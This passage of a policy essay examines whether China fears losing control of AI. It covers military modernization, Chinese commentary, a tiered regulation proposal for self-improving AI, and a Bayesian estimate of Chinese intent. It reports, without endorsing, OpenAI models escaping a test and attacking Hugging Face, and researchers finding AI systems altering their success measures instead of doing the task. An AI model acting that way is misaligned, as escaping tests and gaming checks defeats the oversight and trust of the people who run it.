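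The military has its own reasons to develop AI quickly. Since 2020 the Party has set 2027 as a milestone for a modernization that includes "intelligentization", the official word for building AI into command, weapons and intelligence. In his September essay Chen wrote that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He had made a similar argument in April, which MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) read as a sign of concern that AI could shift the balance of power. An official with that fear will usually want more military AI, sooner. Except for the understanding on nuclear weapons and whatever Xi agreed to in Shenzhen, there is little public sign that worry about losing control of AI has restrained the Chinese military.

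### A debate about control and speed

In a September 2026 essay, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asked whether the Chinese discussion resembles the American one. She argued that Chinese officials want AI to advance quickly and stay under state control, and that hardly anyone raises the possibility that it should not advance at all.

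Much of what Chinese readers see fits her description. In July, the website of *Qiushi* published a commentary on the OpenAI models that escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The writer explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the planet into paper clips, cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control, and reported that more and more people considered the risk real. So the Party was telling its own members, in Chinese, about the danger Xi had just described to foreigners. But the writer also insisted that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop AI, blamed the incident on American neglect of safety, and ended with the familiar complaint about overstretching national security.

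Zheng Youde made a similar argument in the business press in September. *防范AI"失控"，中美如何合作* (Zheng, 2026) said that the recent incidents called for a serious assessment of the risk but could not justify a pause. Zheng found it odd that American companies kept racing while issuing warnings, and suspected that they might be using the subject to strengthen their position. He still wanted the Chinese and American governments to cooperate on testing and early warning.

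Other contributions don't fit Lee's description so easily. An essay from the *Economic Observer*, a Chinese business newspaper, which appeared online as Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), proposed five levels of regulation for AI that improves itself:

1. Ordinary help with research would need no special limits.
2. Systems that optimize toward a fixed goal would run in isolation and keep logs.
3. Systems that propose their own ideas and change their own structure would face limits on resources and compulsory outside tests.
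4. Systems that do most of the research would need a special permit and continuous audits.
5. Fully self-improving AI would be off limits without supervision, and any experiment would need an international assessment.

This proposal is stricter than any principle in Framework 3.0, and the essay appeared two months before Amodei asked for a slowdown. It was only a newspaper essay, and the government hasn't adopted the idea, but it shows that Chinese writers can publicly propose limits on AI development and that some do.

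Scientists are also divided. Ma Xingjun of Fudan University studies how to make self-improvement safe, and has found AI systems changing the measure of success instead of finishing the task. But he told the reporter Zhang Jing (2026), in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, that talk of an AI doomsday was exaggerated. Some Chinese interest in AI risk is too old to be explained by a campaign to slow American AI. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote an article in 2015 about the risks of highly advanced AI, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

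A shared vocabulary hides some of these differences. In January 2026 Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. People generally use the term to mean the opposite of control, so one official can use it to warn of a rogue agent and another to warn of rumors the censors can't stop.

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), Yaqiu Wang argues that the lack of public resistance to AI in China reflects political control rather than consent, and she wants American negotiators to understand this. Her argument makes the published debate harder to use as evidence that China is or isn't worried about AI. Chinese people who want AI stopped can't easily organize a protest or sue a developer, so public silence doesn't show a lack of concern. An alarming article in *Qiushi*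 shows what the Party is willing to let people read, which may not be what its leaders worry about.

### Whose fear, and at what price

The domestic record shows that different groups in China have different fears about AI. Chen and the security services are afraid of foreigners who use AI against the Party, and because of that fear China has for years accepted the drawbacks of censorship, registration and restrictions on data. Economic planners and the army are mainly afraid of falling behind. Fear of losing control of AI itself is best documented among scientists such as Yao and Zeng, and since about 2024 it has spread to the people who write technical standards and test models.

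Xi's own view is harder to establish. He has told the Politburo as well as foreigners that AI must stay controllable, so he didn't invent the idea for Washington. But he may simply think a state should control any powerful technology.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this should move a skeptic. Take the American official who thought there was a 30 percent chance that Chinese leaders really feared losing control. Suppose she thinks a government with that fear would have issued the domestic warnings about shutdown and deception 70 percent of the time, and one without it 35 percent of the time. The warnings would raise her estimate to 46 percent, a much larger increase than a speech would produce. But China has set no binding limit on frontier models. If she expects that from 80 percent of governments in China's position that have the fear and 95 percent of those that don't, her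 estimate falls to 42 percent.

The absence of limits doesn't change her view further, because even a government that fears the risks can, if its country is behind, point out that a pause in Shanghai wouldn't stop AI development in California.

Of the competing assessments, Carnegie's fits this evidence best. MIRI is right that Beijing is willing to talk, but most of the quotations it cites don't show why. Colville is right that practice lags behind the rhetoric, though a government can be slow to act on a fear it really has. In Carnegie's assessment, Sheehan expects each country to reduce the risks as far as its own interests require, and for China so far that has meant warnings, research, voluntary standards and some tests. To guard against loss of control, China has used some of its researchers' time and inconvenienced its companies somewhat, but it hasn't yet given up a model, an open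 release or an adoption target.
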